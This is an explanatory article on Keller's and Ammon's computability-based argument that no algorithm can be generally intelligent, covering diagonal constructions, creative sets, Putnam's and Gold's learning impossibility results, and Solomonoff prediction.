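# Can any algorithm be generally intelligent? The argument from finite descriptions and unavoidable blind spots

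## What is the argument that no algorithm can be generally intelligent?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means machine intelligence with broad competence over many kinds of task, including tasks that are new to the machine, though people dispute how broad the competence has to be. Most of the debate over whether anyone will build AGI is about what existing systems can do and how fast they improve. A few writers think the question can be settled in advance by mathematics, at least for machines that only run programs. They argue that every algorithm is a finite text, so it captures only a limited set of patterns, and that for each algorithm one can construct a further pattern that it misses. An intelligence with such a gap would not be general, so they conclude that no algorithm can be generally intelligent, however much data, hardware or electricity it uses.

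Andreas Keller has given the fullest current statement of this argument, in essays for the website Against Professional Philosophy between 2023 and 2026. He took its central idea from the mathematician Kurt Ammon. The mathematics comes from computability theory, which studies what computers can and cannot do with unlimited time and memory. In the opening instalment of his current series, *Creativistic Philosophy*, Keller suggests that schools could teach the subject in the 8th to 10th grades, and small examples with whole numbers are enough to explain most of the ideas.

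### Algorithms and halting

An *algorithm*, or *program*, is a finite text of instructions that a computer can carry out. The third instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy* starts with a program that tests whether a number is even by reading its last digit. The program outputs "true" for 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 and "false" for any other digit. For the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the outputs alternate between false and true forever.

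A somewhat longer program fills a table in which column n marks the numbers divisible by n. The table has infinitely many rows and columns, so the program cannot finish one column before it starts the next. It works along the diagonals instead, starting in the top left corner, and reaches every cell after finitely many steps. The program can be written in less than a page of code, but after it has run for a while its output is longer than its own text, so Keller regards an algorithm as a compressed description of the pattern it produces.

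A program *halts* on an input if it stops after finitely many steps and gives an output. Consider a program that takes a number *n* and tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number whose double is *n*. Given 10, it stops at 5, but given 7, it runs forever because no whole number doubles to 7. This program computes a *partial function*, which may give no output for some inputs. If the program is changed to end the search at *n* and output 0, it halts on every input and computes a *total function*, which gives an output for every input. A *computable pattern* is an infinite sequence, or a yes/no property, that some always-halting program produces.

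### Coding data and listing programs

Computability theory deals mostly with functions that turn whole numbers into whole numbers. It also applies to machines that handle pictures, speech and text, because a simple program can turn any digital data into a number and back again. Logicians call such a code a *Gödel numbering*, after Kurt Gödel, who used one to turn logical formulas into numbers. Computers store all data as strings of 0s and 1s, and the eighth instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026) codes each string by putting a 1 in front of it, reading the result as a binary number, and subtracting 1.

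| Data | With a 1 in front | Read as a number | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 00 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 01 | 101 | 5 | 4 |
| 001 | 1001 | 9 | 8 |
| 011 | 1011 | 11 | 10 |

The extra 1 distinguishes 01 from 001, which would both equal 1 as ordinary binary numbers. Decoding reverses the steps. Adding 1 to the code 10 gives 11, which is 1011 in binary, and removing the first digit leaves 011. Every string has exactly one code, and every number from 1 upwards is the code of exactly one string. A theorem about functions on numbers therefore also applies to programs that take photographs or other programs as input, because both can be written as strings.

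An *enumeration* is a list, possibly endless, that one program generates item by item. Keller's example in the tenth instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026) is the list of constant functions. The function C1 outputs 1 whatever its input, C2 always outputs 2, and so on. One short program can write out the programs for all of them by changing one number each time. The function that returns its input is just as easy to compute, but it is not on the list because it is not constant.

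One program can also enumerate every program in a given programming language. It writes out all strings of symbols in order of length and discards those that break the language's grammar. *An Effective Procedure for Computing "Uncomputable" Functions* (Ammon, 2013) fixes such a list for the programs of Turing machines, the idealised computers Alan Turing described in 1936, and identifies each program by its position. All the always-halting programs are on the list, but they are hard to separate from the rest. *Beyond Turing Machines* (Ammon, 2009) proves that no Turing machine produces a sequence of all the computable total functions. The proof uses a *diagonal construction*, which builds a new item that differs from the *n*th item of a list at the *n*th place and so cannot be on the list.

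### The universal machine and the halting problem

Since programs can serve as data, one program can run all the others. A *universal machine* takes the text of any program and an input, and runs that program on that input. Everyday computers are universal machines except that their memory is finite. A universal machine can produce every computable pattern if someone supplies the right program. The argument that follows concerns patterns that a given algorithm cannot find on its own, even though computers can produce them.

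If the supplied program runs forever, so does the universal machine running it, so it would be useful to know in advance whether a program will halt. The *halting problem*, in its usual form, is to determine whether any given program halts on any given input. No program can solve it. In the eleventh instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026), Keller discusses the more demanding problem of determining whether a given program halts on *all* its inputs. Running the program can confirm that it halts on one input, but no amount of running can confirm that it halts on infinitely many.

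His proof connects three programs in a pipeline. The first writes out all strings of symbols, and the second lets through only those that are grammatical programs. If a third could let through only the programs that halt on all inputs, the pipeline would enumerate all the total functions, which Ammon's theorem rules out. Programmers know how to write the first two programs, so the third must be impossible.

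Keller derives from this that no program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. For any program *p*, we can write another that runs *p*, discards the result and outputs 1. If *p* halts on every input, this new program does the same thing as one that simply outputs 1, and otherwise it does not. A general test for sameness would therefore solve the halting problem. The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but we can still settle particular cases. For example, the even-number test obviously halts.

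### Shortest programs and unprovable statements

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A million alternations of "true" and "false" have low complexity, because one line of code with a loop will print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because there is usually no description much shorter than the full record. Low complexity therefore indicates regularity in the data. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for arbitrary data, and Keller uses this fact in a second argument for his conclusion. If some compression program always found the shortest description, one could compute the complexity by measuring the length of its output. Every compression program must therefore fail to find regularities in some data.

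Gödel's *incompleteness* theorem of 1931 is the most famous result of this family. It concerns formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check every proof. If such a theory contains basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then it can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. Mathematicians can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the enlarged theory is also incomplete. Because a program can list everything that a formal theory proves, Keller treats "formal theory" and "algorithm" as two names for the same thing. His argument about learning machines, however, requires only the simpler result that no program can list all the total functions and nothing else.

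### From Ammon to Keller

Parts of the argument date to the 1940s. Emil Post, one of the founders of computability theory, wrote in 1941 that the logical process is "essentially creative", and in 1944 he named a class of sets connected with incompleteness "creative sets". Ammon's 1987 doctoral dissertation at the University of Hamburg, *The automatic development of concepts and methods*, applied these ideas to AI and introduced the concept of a creative system. *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (Ammon, 2016) describes such a system as one that can determine outputs of functions that no program computes.

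Ammon was building software at the time as well as proving theorems. *The Automatic Acquisition of Proof Methods* (Ammon, 1988) described SHUNYATA, a program that built theorem-proving methods from scratch, using each partial method as the basis for a stronger one. It proved SAM's Lemma, which was then close to the limit of what automated provers could do. By Ammon's account, the proof was simpler than any known before. The mathematical work is in the papers of 2009, 2013 and 2016.

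Keller, who calls Ammon an old friend, published a long essay on these ideas in *Borderless Philosophy* in 2019. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he condensed the case against algorithmic AGI into *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, published by Against Professional Philosophy. It is still the best single statement of the case. The series *Creativistic Philosophy* began in August 2025 and had reached its twelfth instalment a year later. It covers the same ideas in smaller steps and extends the conclusions much further, into the philosophy of science and of culture. In the series, Keller calls anything that no single formal theory can describe completely a "proteon", after Proteus, the shape-changing sea god of Greek myth. The twelfth instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026) counts human reason among the proteons.

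### The five premises

Keller does not number his premises, but the argument comes to these:

1. Every current AI system, and every learning procedure that makes one, is an algorithm.
2. An algorithm is a finite text and expresses a limited set of patterns.
3. For each learning algorithm there is a computable regularity that it cannot find.
4. General intelligence includes the ability to find arbitrary computable regularities in arbitrary data.
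5. Human beings do not have this limitation.

Premise 1 describes how engineers make AI systems. A learning algorithm takes training data and returns a model, which is another program that turns inputs into outputs. Many learning algorithms and models also use random numbers. Keller counts these as part of the input, so that what remains is an ordinary algorithm. A model is still an algorithm however large or complex it is.

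Premise 2 rests on the idea that a finite text holds a finite amount of information. Loops let a short program produce an endless output, but Keller holds in the fifth instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy* (2025) that they yield only repetitions of certain types, and that other patterns would require a differently built program. This is a helpful intuition but a weaker premise than it looks, because being finite does not by itself confine a program to a narrow range of patterns. For example, a universal machine and the program that lists all programs both have finite texts.

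Keller also states the point too broadly when he writes that there are always more computable truths about the natural numbers than one algorithm can calculate. A single program can run all programs on all inputs, a few steps of each at a time, and so eventually report every correct result of the form "program *p* gives output *v* for input *n*". But no program can list all and only the programs that halt on every input. This claim is more exact than premise 2, and it is the one that supports premise 3.

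Keller applies the theorem to learning machines by numbering all possible sets of training data, using a code like the one in the table. For each number, the learning algorithm returns a model after a finite time. Keller sets aside learning algorithms that sometimes fail to halt as useless. If the models also always halt, each computes a total function on coded data, so the learning algorithm enumerates total functions. No such enumeration contains every total computable function, so there is some computable function that the learning algorithm will never return as its model, whatever training data it receives. The diagonal construction yields a program for that function from the text of the learning algorithm. Someone can then design a second learning algorithm that covers the missing function, but it will have a missing function of its own.

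Such a gap is a *blind spot in principle*: a computable pattern that the system can never produce or learn, however much time and data it gets. It differs from a *practical failure*, a task that the system gets wrong now but could get right with more data, more time or a better design. There is plenty of evidence of practical failures, but it doesn't show whether a system has blind spots in principle. Keller also applies premise 3 to the AI agents that now write software, arguing that any automatic programmer must either leave some specifications unanswered or return wrong programs for some of them.

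Premise 4 moves the argument from mathematics to the definition of general intelligence. In a 2023 essay for Against Professional Philosophy, Keller defines general intelligence as "the ability to discover arbitrary (computable) regularities in arbitrary data", and adds that this ability should at least be a part of anything that deserves the name. In January 2026 he described AGI as a system that can solve every solvable problem. Both definitions require *universal intelligence*, the ability to master every computable pattern or task. A system that misses a single pattern fails this standard, even if nobody cares about that pattern.

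Keller acknowledges that premise 5 has a different status from the others. In the seventh instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy* (2025), he calls it the Creativity Hypothesis and says the rest of the series will presuppose it.

### What follows from the premises

Each learning algorithm misses some computable regularity (premise 3), but a general intelligence can find any computable regularity (premise 4), so no learning algorithm is generally intelligent. Premise 1 extends this conclusion to the AI systems people build. Premise 2 explains why one might expect this result, but the proof does not rely on it.

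This reasoning is not about human beings, so Keller needs premise 5 to conclude that people have something algorithms lack. Someone who rejects premise 5 can still accept that no algorithm is generally intelligent in Keller's sense, but must then allow that perhaps no person is either.

The argument's greatest strength is its scope. It does not depend on a system's architecture, amount of training data or hardware speed, so it applies to learning methods not yet invented as well as to present ones. It is also compatible with almost any achievement. Keller expected in 2023 that algorithmic AI would continue to produce important and impressive results wherever data contain regularities that a program can exploit. A system that won every competition and passed every examination would not refute him, because he claims only that some pattern would remain beyond its reach. This compatibility also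 makes it hard to say what the claim implies for any task that people care about.

In the 2023 essay for Against Professional Philosophy, Keller says that building an AGI should be technically possible, and might even be quite simple, provided the machine is not purely algorithmic. He imagines a conventional AI system that a separate physical process extends from time to time, at moments the system's program does not control, much as mutations alter an organism. He expects such a machine to be slow, prone to error, and beyond anyone's control, including its own. For these reasons he thinks superintelligence, meaning intelligence that can grow without bound, is very probably impossible.

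There are three main replies to the argument. The first is that human minds are bounded too, so the same reasoning would deny general intelligence to people. The second is that incompleteness limits what a system can guarantee to be true, not how usefully competent it can be. Ammon himself quotes Turing's remark that freedom from error "is not a requirement for intelligence". The third disputes premise 4, on the grounds that "general" never meant "universal" and a system can be generally intelligent without being able to learn everything.

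## Is there always a pattern that a given algorithm misses?

Keller's case depends on the theorem that no program lists all the total computable functions and nothing else. The proof is elementary, and Keller notes that Hartley Rogers's standard computability textbook introduces it on page 10. The theorem gives good support to premise 3, that each learning algorithm misses some computable regularity, provided that every model the algorithm returns always halts. It gives much less support to premise 2, that a finite text expresses only a limited set of patterns.

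### The proof

Suppose that a program P takes a number n and returns another program, P_n. Running P on 1, 2, 3 and so on produces the list P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on. Suppose also that every program on the list halts on every input, so that each computes a total function. In his 2023 essay for Against Professional Philosophy, Keller uses the list to define a new function:

f(n) = P_n(n) + 1

To compute f for the input 5, we run P on 5 to get the program P_5, run P_5 on the input 5, and add 1 to the result. Each step ends after a finite time, so f has a value for every input, and these instructions are a program for it. But f is not on the list, because it differs from each program P_n on the input n, where its value is 1 more than P_n's.

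The proof assumes nothing else about P, so any program that lists only total functions omits at least one total function, however long or sophisticated the program is. For the list of constant functions, where the nth function always outputs n, the construction gives f(n) = n + 1, which is not constant.

### The divisibility table

The construction also works for yes/no properties if we swap "yes" and "no" instead of adding 1. Keller's table from the third instalment of *Creativistic Philosophy*, where column n marks the numbers divisible by n, starts like this:

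| Number | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **yes** | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | **yes** | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | **yes** | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | **yes** | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no | **yes** |

Every number is divisible by itself, so every entry on the diagonal is "yes". Column 1 is also all "yes", so the table already contains this pattern, and the construction has to change the diagonal rather than just copy it. Swapping the answers gives "no" for every number, which is the property "never". No column matches this property, because column n has a "yes" in row n.

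We can easily add what is missing. In the fourth instalment, Keller moves every column one place to the right and puts the new one first. Column 1 is now "never", and each later column n marks the numbers divisible by n − 1. The new diagonal begins with "no", and its second entry is "yes" because 2 is divisible by 1. All the others are "no", because no number above 2 is divisible by the number just before it. Swapping the answers gives "every number except 2", which is not in the enlarged table. We can insert that too and repeat the procedure:

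| Columns of the table | Diagonal | Missing property |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 1, by 2, by 3, … | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes, … | never |
| Never; then the columns above | no, yes, no, no, no, … | every number except 2 |
| Every number except 2; never; then the original columns | yes, no, yes, yes, no, … | 2, and every number from 5 upwards |

Adding infinitely many columns does not help either. Keller shows how to merge two infinite tables by alternating their columns. If we merge the divisibility table with one whose column k marks the numbers up to k, the diagonal of the merged table is "yes" for 1 and "no" for every other number, so the merged table lacks the opposite property, "greater than 1". In the fifth instalment, Keller considers programs that add such columns automatically, and the same construction applies to them.

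The missing properties in these examples are very simple. A program for "never" needs one instruction, while the program for the whole table needs a divisibility test and a way to move through the cells. The table program omits "never" even though its text is long enough to hold it.

A table can also contain a column that comes very close to a property the table omits. Column 1,000,000 of the original table agrees with "never" on every number below a million. The proof guarantees only that each column is wrong about at least one number. Such a blind spot might therefore be far less serious than the name suggests.

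### Why every program on the list must halt

The construction of f works only if P_n halts on n, because otherwise there is no result to add 1 to. Without this condition, we could list all programs, Q_1, Q_2, Q_3 and so on, and define d(n) = Q_n(n) + 1. The instructions for computing d are a program, so they appear on the list, say as Q_m. Given the input m, Q_m has to run Q_m on m and then add 1, so it starts a copy of itself on the same input, which starts another copy, and so on forever. The function d therefore has no value at m, and the contradiction never arises.

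The logician Stephen Kleene ran into this obstacle in the 1930s, when his teacher Alonzo Church proposed that his formalism covered every function that people can compute by a fixed routine. In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, Kleene (1981) recalls trying to refute Church by using a diagonal argument to construct a function outside the formalism. He soon saw that no routine could carry out the construction, and he "became overnight a supporter of the thesis".

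The list has a gap wherever a program runs forever. No program can fill all the gaps, because finding them would mean solving the halting problem. *More on the Diagonal* (2013), a post on the computer science blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, defines a list with a 0 in every gap. Every column is then total, and the diagonal construction gives a total function that differs from every column. The columns include every total computable function, so the new function cannot be computable.

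A program can ensure that every computation in the table halts by imposing a time limit. Suppose we run the nth program on each input m for at most 2^m steps and enter a 0 if it has not finished. One program can fill in this whole table, and every column is total, so the table must omit some total computable function. The diagonal construction gives one such function. If a program computed it within the time limit on every input, that program's column would contain it, so every program for the function must exceed the limit on some input. The time limit therefore excludes some patterns that take longer to compute.

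Programmers can also guarantee that every program halts by restricting the language to loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such programs compute the *primitive recursive* functions, which include addition, multiplication, powers and most other functions of everyday arithmetic. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, apply the "diagonal plus 1" construction to these functions. The resulting function is not primitive recursive, but an ordinary Turing machine can compute it.

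Wilhelm Ackermann had already published a proof in 1928 that a particular computable function lies outside this class. In the 1930s, Rózsa Péter developed a series of wider classes, which Kleene describes as the double recursive functions, the triple recursive functions, and so on. Each wider class also consists of total functions that a program can list, so each has a diagonal function outside it.

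Ord and Kieu conclude that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute *its own* diagonal function. They name seven properties that no class of machines can combine. Most are modest, such as branching on a condition or feeding the result of one computation into another. Each class lacks at least one of the seven, which is why the diagonal argument does not produce a contradiction. No primitive recursive program can run all the others. Turing machines can run one another, but they cannot always determine whether a machine will run forever when given its own code.

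### Creative and productive sets

The diagonal construction mechanically converts the text of any program that lists only total functions into the text of a program for a total function missing from the list. The terms "creative set" and "productive set" come from the study of constructions like this.

*Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (Post, 1944) studies sets of numbers whose members a program can list. Post considered all statements of the form "this program lists the number n". One program can write down all the true statements of this form. It starts every listing program, keeps them all running, and writes down the matching statement each time one of them lists a number. But no program can write down all the false statements and nothing else. Post showed how to take any program that lists only false statements and construct a false statement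 that it omits.

If we give each statement a number, the numbers of the true statements form a *creative set*. In general, a set is creative if it meets two conditions:

- A program can list all its members.
- A computable function takes any program that lists only numbers outside the set, and returns a further number outside the set that the program does not list.

Post chose the word "creative" because applying the function repeatedly never completes the list of numbers outside the set. If we start with a program that lists nothing, the function gives us one number outside the set. We add that number to the list, apply the function again to get another, and so on. A single program can generate this whole endless sequence, but applying the function to that program gives another number outside the set that isn't in the sequence.

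The term *productive set* comes from Dekker's *Productive sets* (1955). A set is productive if some computable function, given any program that lists only members of the set, returns a member that the program omits. A creative set is one that a program can list and whose complement, everything outside the set, is productive. O'Reilly's *Theory of Computation* describes productive sets as "effectively non r.e." A set is r.e. (recursively enumerable) if a program can list it, and "effectively" means that we can compute a counterexample to any program proposed as a complete list.

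The programs for total functions form a productive set, as Dushskii notes in *Productive set*, and so do the true statements of elementary arithmetic. The diagonal construction is the function that produces the missing program. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Creative set*, the provable formulas of many formal theories form creative sets, which connects these ideas to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

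The construction in these definitions is guaranteed to return a new total function only if the given program lists only total functions. If one program on the list runs forever on some input, the result may do so too. Post acknowledges a corresponding gap for his creative set, because there is no general method of telling whether a given program lists only numbers outside the set. Extending a list safely therefore requires already knowing that the list is sound, which the construction does not establish.

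### Does finite length limit what a program can express?

Keller uses premise 2 to explain the theorem. In the fifth instalment, he writes that finite information "can only describe a limited set of patterns", so we should not be surprised if an algorithm misses others.

The universal machine is a counterexample to this explanation, even though someone has to give it the right program. A program that runs all programs, a few steps of each at a time, eventually computes every value of every total computable function without any input, so the patterns don't have to come from outside.

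The output of this program also includes fragments from programs that give some answers and then run forever. If a program has answered the first thousand inputs and is still working on the next, there may be no way to tell whether it will ever answer. The universal machine covers every pattern, but it does not separate the complete ones from the incomplete ones.

So the theorem describes a choice between always halting and covering everything:

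| What the list contains | Does every program on it always halt? | Does it cover every total computable function? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant functions | yes | no |
| Primitive recursive functions | yes | no |
| All programs with a time limit | yes | no |
| All programs | no | yes |
| Exactly the programs that always halt | yes | yes, but no program can produce this list |

The programs that produce the first four lists are all finite. Finite length alone cannot explain why some of the lists are incomplete, because a finite program can list all programs. The number of total computable functions doesn't explain it either, because they can all be put in a list. We could get this last list by taking the list of all programs and crossing out those that sometimes run forever. The list exists mathematically, but no program can do all the crossing out.

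Keller accepts most of this. In the sixth instalment, he stresses the words "and only those", explaining that all programs can go on one list but it is impossible to tell which of them compute yes/no properties defined for every number. In the tenth, he states that the proof relies on the functions being total, and in the eleventh he adds that it fails if the table may have an empty cell where the contradiction would occur. In the twelfth, from August 2026, he writes in nearly the same terms as the table above that a program that generates total functions must either miss some or also produce some that are not total.

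Yet he continues to present finite length as the underlying reason. In the tenth instalment, he says that describing the set of total functions would take "an infinite amount of program text", where describing the set means producing all the right programs and no others. The claim is true only if the wrong programs must be excluded, since a finite program can produce all the right programs along with many wrong ones. Readers who remember only the slogan about finite texts will misunderstand what the theorem rules out.

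Finite length does limit what programs can express in one sense. There are only as many finite texts as whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved in 1891 that there are more infinite sequences of digits than whole numbers, so most infinite sequences have no program. Keller makes a similar point about real numbers in a note to the twelfth instalment. But this does not support his argument about intelligence, because he defines general intelligence as the ability to discover *computable* regularities, and each of those has a finite program by definition.

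Premise 2 must therefore be restricted to programs that list only total functions. For any such program, we can construct a total function that it omits. This weaker premise is true, and it is enough for Keller's argument wherever he can show that a learning system returns only programs that always halt.

### Expressing a pattern and finding it

Once we number the training sets and the questions a model can receive, we can describe the function a learning algorithm misses. To find the function's value for question n, we train a model on training set n, ask it question n, and add 1 to the number of its answer. The model trained on set n must disagree with this function on question n, but it may agree on every other question.

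This proof works only if every model halts on every question. Keller includes this condition by describing models as programs for total functions, and in a note to the 2023 essay he calls programs that sometimes run forever "faulty". The condition is reasonable for a practical product, and engineers can enforce it with a time limit, in which case the theorem applies. But it does not follow from the fact that learning algorithms are finite.

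A "learner" could accept the text of any program as training data and return that program unchanged as its model. This learner always halts, because copying a finite text takes finite time. For every computable pattern, some training data will make it return a correct model, so it has no blind spot of the kind that Keller describes. The diagonal proof does not apply to it because some of its other models run forever on some questions.

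The copying program learns nothing from examples, because whoever gave it the program to copy had already found the pattern. Keller could fairly reply that his learning algorithms receive samples of a pattern, such as pairs of inputs and outputs, and construct a program that fits them. The copying program does not do this, so it fails as a learner for a reason unrelated to the theorem about lists of total functions.

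The theorem still fails if the data are restricted to examples. Suppose a learner sees the values of an unknown function for 1, 2, 3 and so on. After k examples, it returns the kth program on the list of all programs, unless a check lasting k steps shows that this program gets one of the examples wrong. If the unknown function is computable, some program for it is on the list, say in place 500. The learner returns that program after 500 examples, so it too returns a correct model for every computable pattern, given the right amount of data. But after 501 examples it moves on to the next program, which will usually be wrong.

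It would be wrong to say that this learner had found the pattern, because it returned the right program only when that program's turn came, and nothing in the examples led it to stay there. A useful definition of learning must require more than the existence of some training data that would make the system return a correct program. It might require the learner to settle on a correct program as examples accumulate. This form of the diagonal proof does not show whether any algorithm can do that for every computable pattern.

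## Which patterns can a learning program never learn?

A simple test of learning is to show a program a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and have it predict each bit before it appears. The program *learns to predict* the sequence if it makes only finitely many errors, so every prediction after some point is right. It may use any amount of time and data, and nobody has to know when its last error occurs. Even by this lenient standard, every predictor that always halts fails on some computable sequence.

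For any computable sequence, some program can predict each bit by running the program that generates the sequence. Which patterns can't be learned therefore depends on the predictor, and the standard proof uses a given predictor to construct a sequence that the predictor fails to learn.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the proof in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal system (an inductive logic) for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam held that no numerical definition of "degree of confirmation" could adequately reconstruct inductive reasoning. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) reduces the objection to two conditions that no method can meet together. A universal method should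 eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable.

For any computable predictor that always halts, a program can generate a sequence of bits that the predictor gets wrong every time. The program runs the predictor to get its first prediction and begins the sequence with the other bit. It then gives the predictor that bit, gets the next prediction, and again writes down the opposite, continuing this way for every later bit. Because a program generates the sequence, the sequence is computable. It is called the predictor's *nemesis*.

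Consider the rule "predict whichever bit has been more frequent so far, and 0 on a tie":

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit of the nemesis |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The nemesis continues 101010… forever. It is one of the simplest patterns, and a rule that repeats the bit from two places earlier soon predicts it perfectly. If that rule's first two predictions are both 0, its own nemesis is 11001100…, which is also very simple.

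The proof about lists of functions guaranteed only that each model gives at least one wrong answer. Putnam's construction is stronger because the predictor gets every bit wrong, however long it trains.

Many predictors give probabilities instead of definite guesses. For these, the construction picks a bit that the predictor considers no more than 50% likely, so the probabilities never converge on the right answers. Random choices don't solve the problem either. Legg (2018) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (first published in 2006) that a program can estimate how likely a randomised predictor is to choose each bit, then generate the less likely one. The predictor is no longer wrong every time, but it does no better than coin tossing.

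### Identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a different model of learning, *identification in the limit*. The learner sees the values of an unknown function for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and after each value it guesses a program. It succeeds if its guesses eventually stop changing and the final program computes the function. Earlier programs may be wrong or run forever on some inputs, so this model covers learners that the proof about lists left out. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the research that grew out of Gold's model.

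*Strong Separation of Learning Classes* (Case, Chen and Jain, 2007) notes that polynomials are an easy class to learn. Suppose the function is x² and the learner always guesses the simplest polynomial through the points it has seen. As it sees the values 0, 1 and 4, it guesses 0, then x, then x². Every later value fits x², so the guess never changes after that.

The primitive recursive functions form a much larger learnable class, because one program can list always-halting programs for all of them. After each example, the learner guesses the first program on the list that reproduces all the examples so far. If the 500th program is the first correct one, each of the 499 before it gives a wrong value somewhere, so finitely many examples rule them all out. The learner then stays with number 500, because it matches every example.

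This method fails on the list of all programs. Suppose program 12 has reproduced every earlier example but is still running on the latest one, while program 90 has already reproduced them all. The learner should wait if program 12 is correct but slow, and switch to program 90 if program 12 will never halt. No general test can determine which is the case, because such a test would solve the halting problem.

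By Gold's theorem, no other method succeeds for every computable function either. Suppose some learner did. After any finite run of examples, there must be a continuation that makes it change its guess. Otherwise it would name the same program for all of the infinitely many computable functions that begin with that run. We can find such a continuation by trying finite continuations one by one. We add it to the run and repeat the search. This procedure computes a function on which the learner changes its guess forever, which contradicts the assumption.

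Jānis Bārzdiņš showed that the result also holds under a looser standard, which lets the learner keep switching programs forever as long as all its guesses are correct from some point on. So premise 3 does not depend on the assumption that every model halts, provided that learning a pattern from examples means eventually guessing only correct programs for it.

### Why two learners cannot always be combined

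Every learner misses some patterns, and combining learners does not always solve this. Lenore and Manuel Blum showed in 1975 that for some pairs of learners, no single learner can learn everything the two can learn between them.

One learner identifies every function that outputs 0 from some point on, by guessing that all the values it has not yet seen are 0. Another identifies every *self-describing* function, meaning a function whose value for input 0 is the number of a program that computes the whole function. This learner reads the number and returns the program. No single learner can identify every function in both classes.

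The proof adapts the one for Gold's theorem. If a learner identifies all the functions ending in 0s, then after any finite run of examples, some continuation makes it change its guess, because infinitely many such functions remain possible. A program can therefore build a function on which the learner never stops changing its guess. By Kleene's recursion theorem, the program can also use its own number as the function's first value. The function is then self-describing, and the learner fails to identify it.

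Suppose the first value is 7,412 and the next fifty are 0. Program 7,412 has output the right values so far but is still running on the latest input. The function may be self-describing, or 7,412 may be an arbitrary first value followed by zeros. If the learner assumes the function is self-describing, it may wait forever for program 7,412 to finish. If it keeps switching between the two hypotheses, it never converges on either.

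Self-describing functions are contrived, and they are easy to learn because the first example reveals the answer. The difficulty also depends on allowing guesses that run forever. Zeugmann and Zilles report that learners whose guesses always halt can be combined into one that learns everything any of them can, even when there are infinitely many of them, if one program can list them. For example, we can combine two predictors that always halt by following whichever has made fewer errors so far. If either makes only finitely many errors on a sequence, so does the combination.

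### How complex must a powerful predictor be?

Keller's premise that a finite text expresses only a limited set of patterns is too broad, but Legg proves a similar, precise result about Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates a sequence. A predictor's nemesis, the sequence that contradicts every one of its predictions, is at most a small, fixed number of bits, *c*, more complex than the predictor. This is because a program can generate the nemesis by running the predictor and reversing each prediction, and the reversing step adds only *c* bits.

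Now suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It does not learn its nemesis, so the nemesis must have complexity above *n*. Since the predictor's complexity is at least that of its nemesis minus *c*, we get:

complexity of the predictor > *n* − *c*

A predictor that covers everything up to 1,000 bits must therefore be about 1,000 bits long itself, however much time and data it has.

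Legg also shows that this bound is nearly exact, by describing a predictor of about *n* + 2 log₂ *n* bits that learns to predict every sequence a program of up to *n* bits can generate. Some number *h* of these programs produce output forever, and the predictor contains the value of *h*. After seeing *k* bits, it runs all the programs in parallel until *h* of them have each produced *k* + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first *k* bits match the data and predicts that program's next bit. Once *k* is large enough, only the programs that never stop producing output reach *k* + 1 bits, and those that generate a different sequence have already failed to match the data.

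Nearly all of this predictor's length is used to store *h*, which is information about which programs run forever. The bound applies only to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A short predictor can still learn infinitely many patterns, including very complex ones. For example, the rule "always predict 0" learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros.

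The same paper shows that any consistent formal theory able to state "predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*" can prove no statement of this form beyond some value of *n*, although many are true. If it could, a short program could search the theory's proofs for the first such statement and output the predictor. The program would need only a fixed text plus the digits of *n*, so the predictor would have a much shorter description than is possible for a predictor that general. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable theories, and infers that building very general predictors must become mainly experimental. Someone could still build such a predictor without being able to prove what it does.

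### Solomonoff's universal predictor

If we drop Putnam's demand for computability, a universal predictor exists. Ray Solomonoff described one in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous.

Solomonoff's predictor uses a universal machine whose program comes from endless coin tosses. It assigns each string of bits the probability that the machine's output begins with that string. A particular program of 100 bits comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a short program contributes far more than a long one. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the predictor takes the probability of the observed string followed by a 1 and divides it by the probability of the observed string alone.

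The usual measure of error for such predictors is *log loss*. If the predictor gave probability *q* to the bit that occurred, the loss is −log₂ *q*. This is 0 for a certain and correct prediction, 1 for a probability of one half, and 2 for a probability of one quarter. Sterkenburg gives the proof of the main bound, which takes one line. If the program generating the sequence has weight *w*, then the predictor gives every observed string a probability of at least *w*, and so:

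total loss ≤ −log₂ *w*

If the program that generates a sequence has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor's total loss over the infinite sequence is at most 100. The predictor loses at least 1 each time it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. Every computable sequence has such a bound, which grows with the length of the program.

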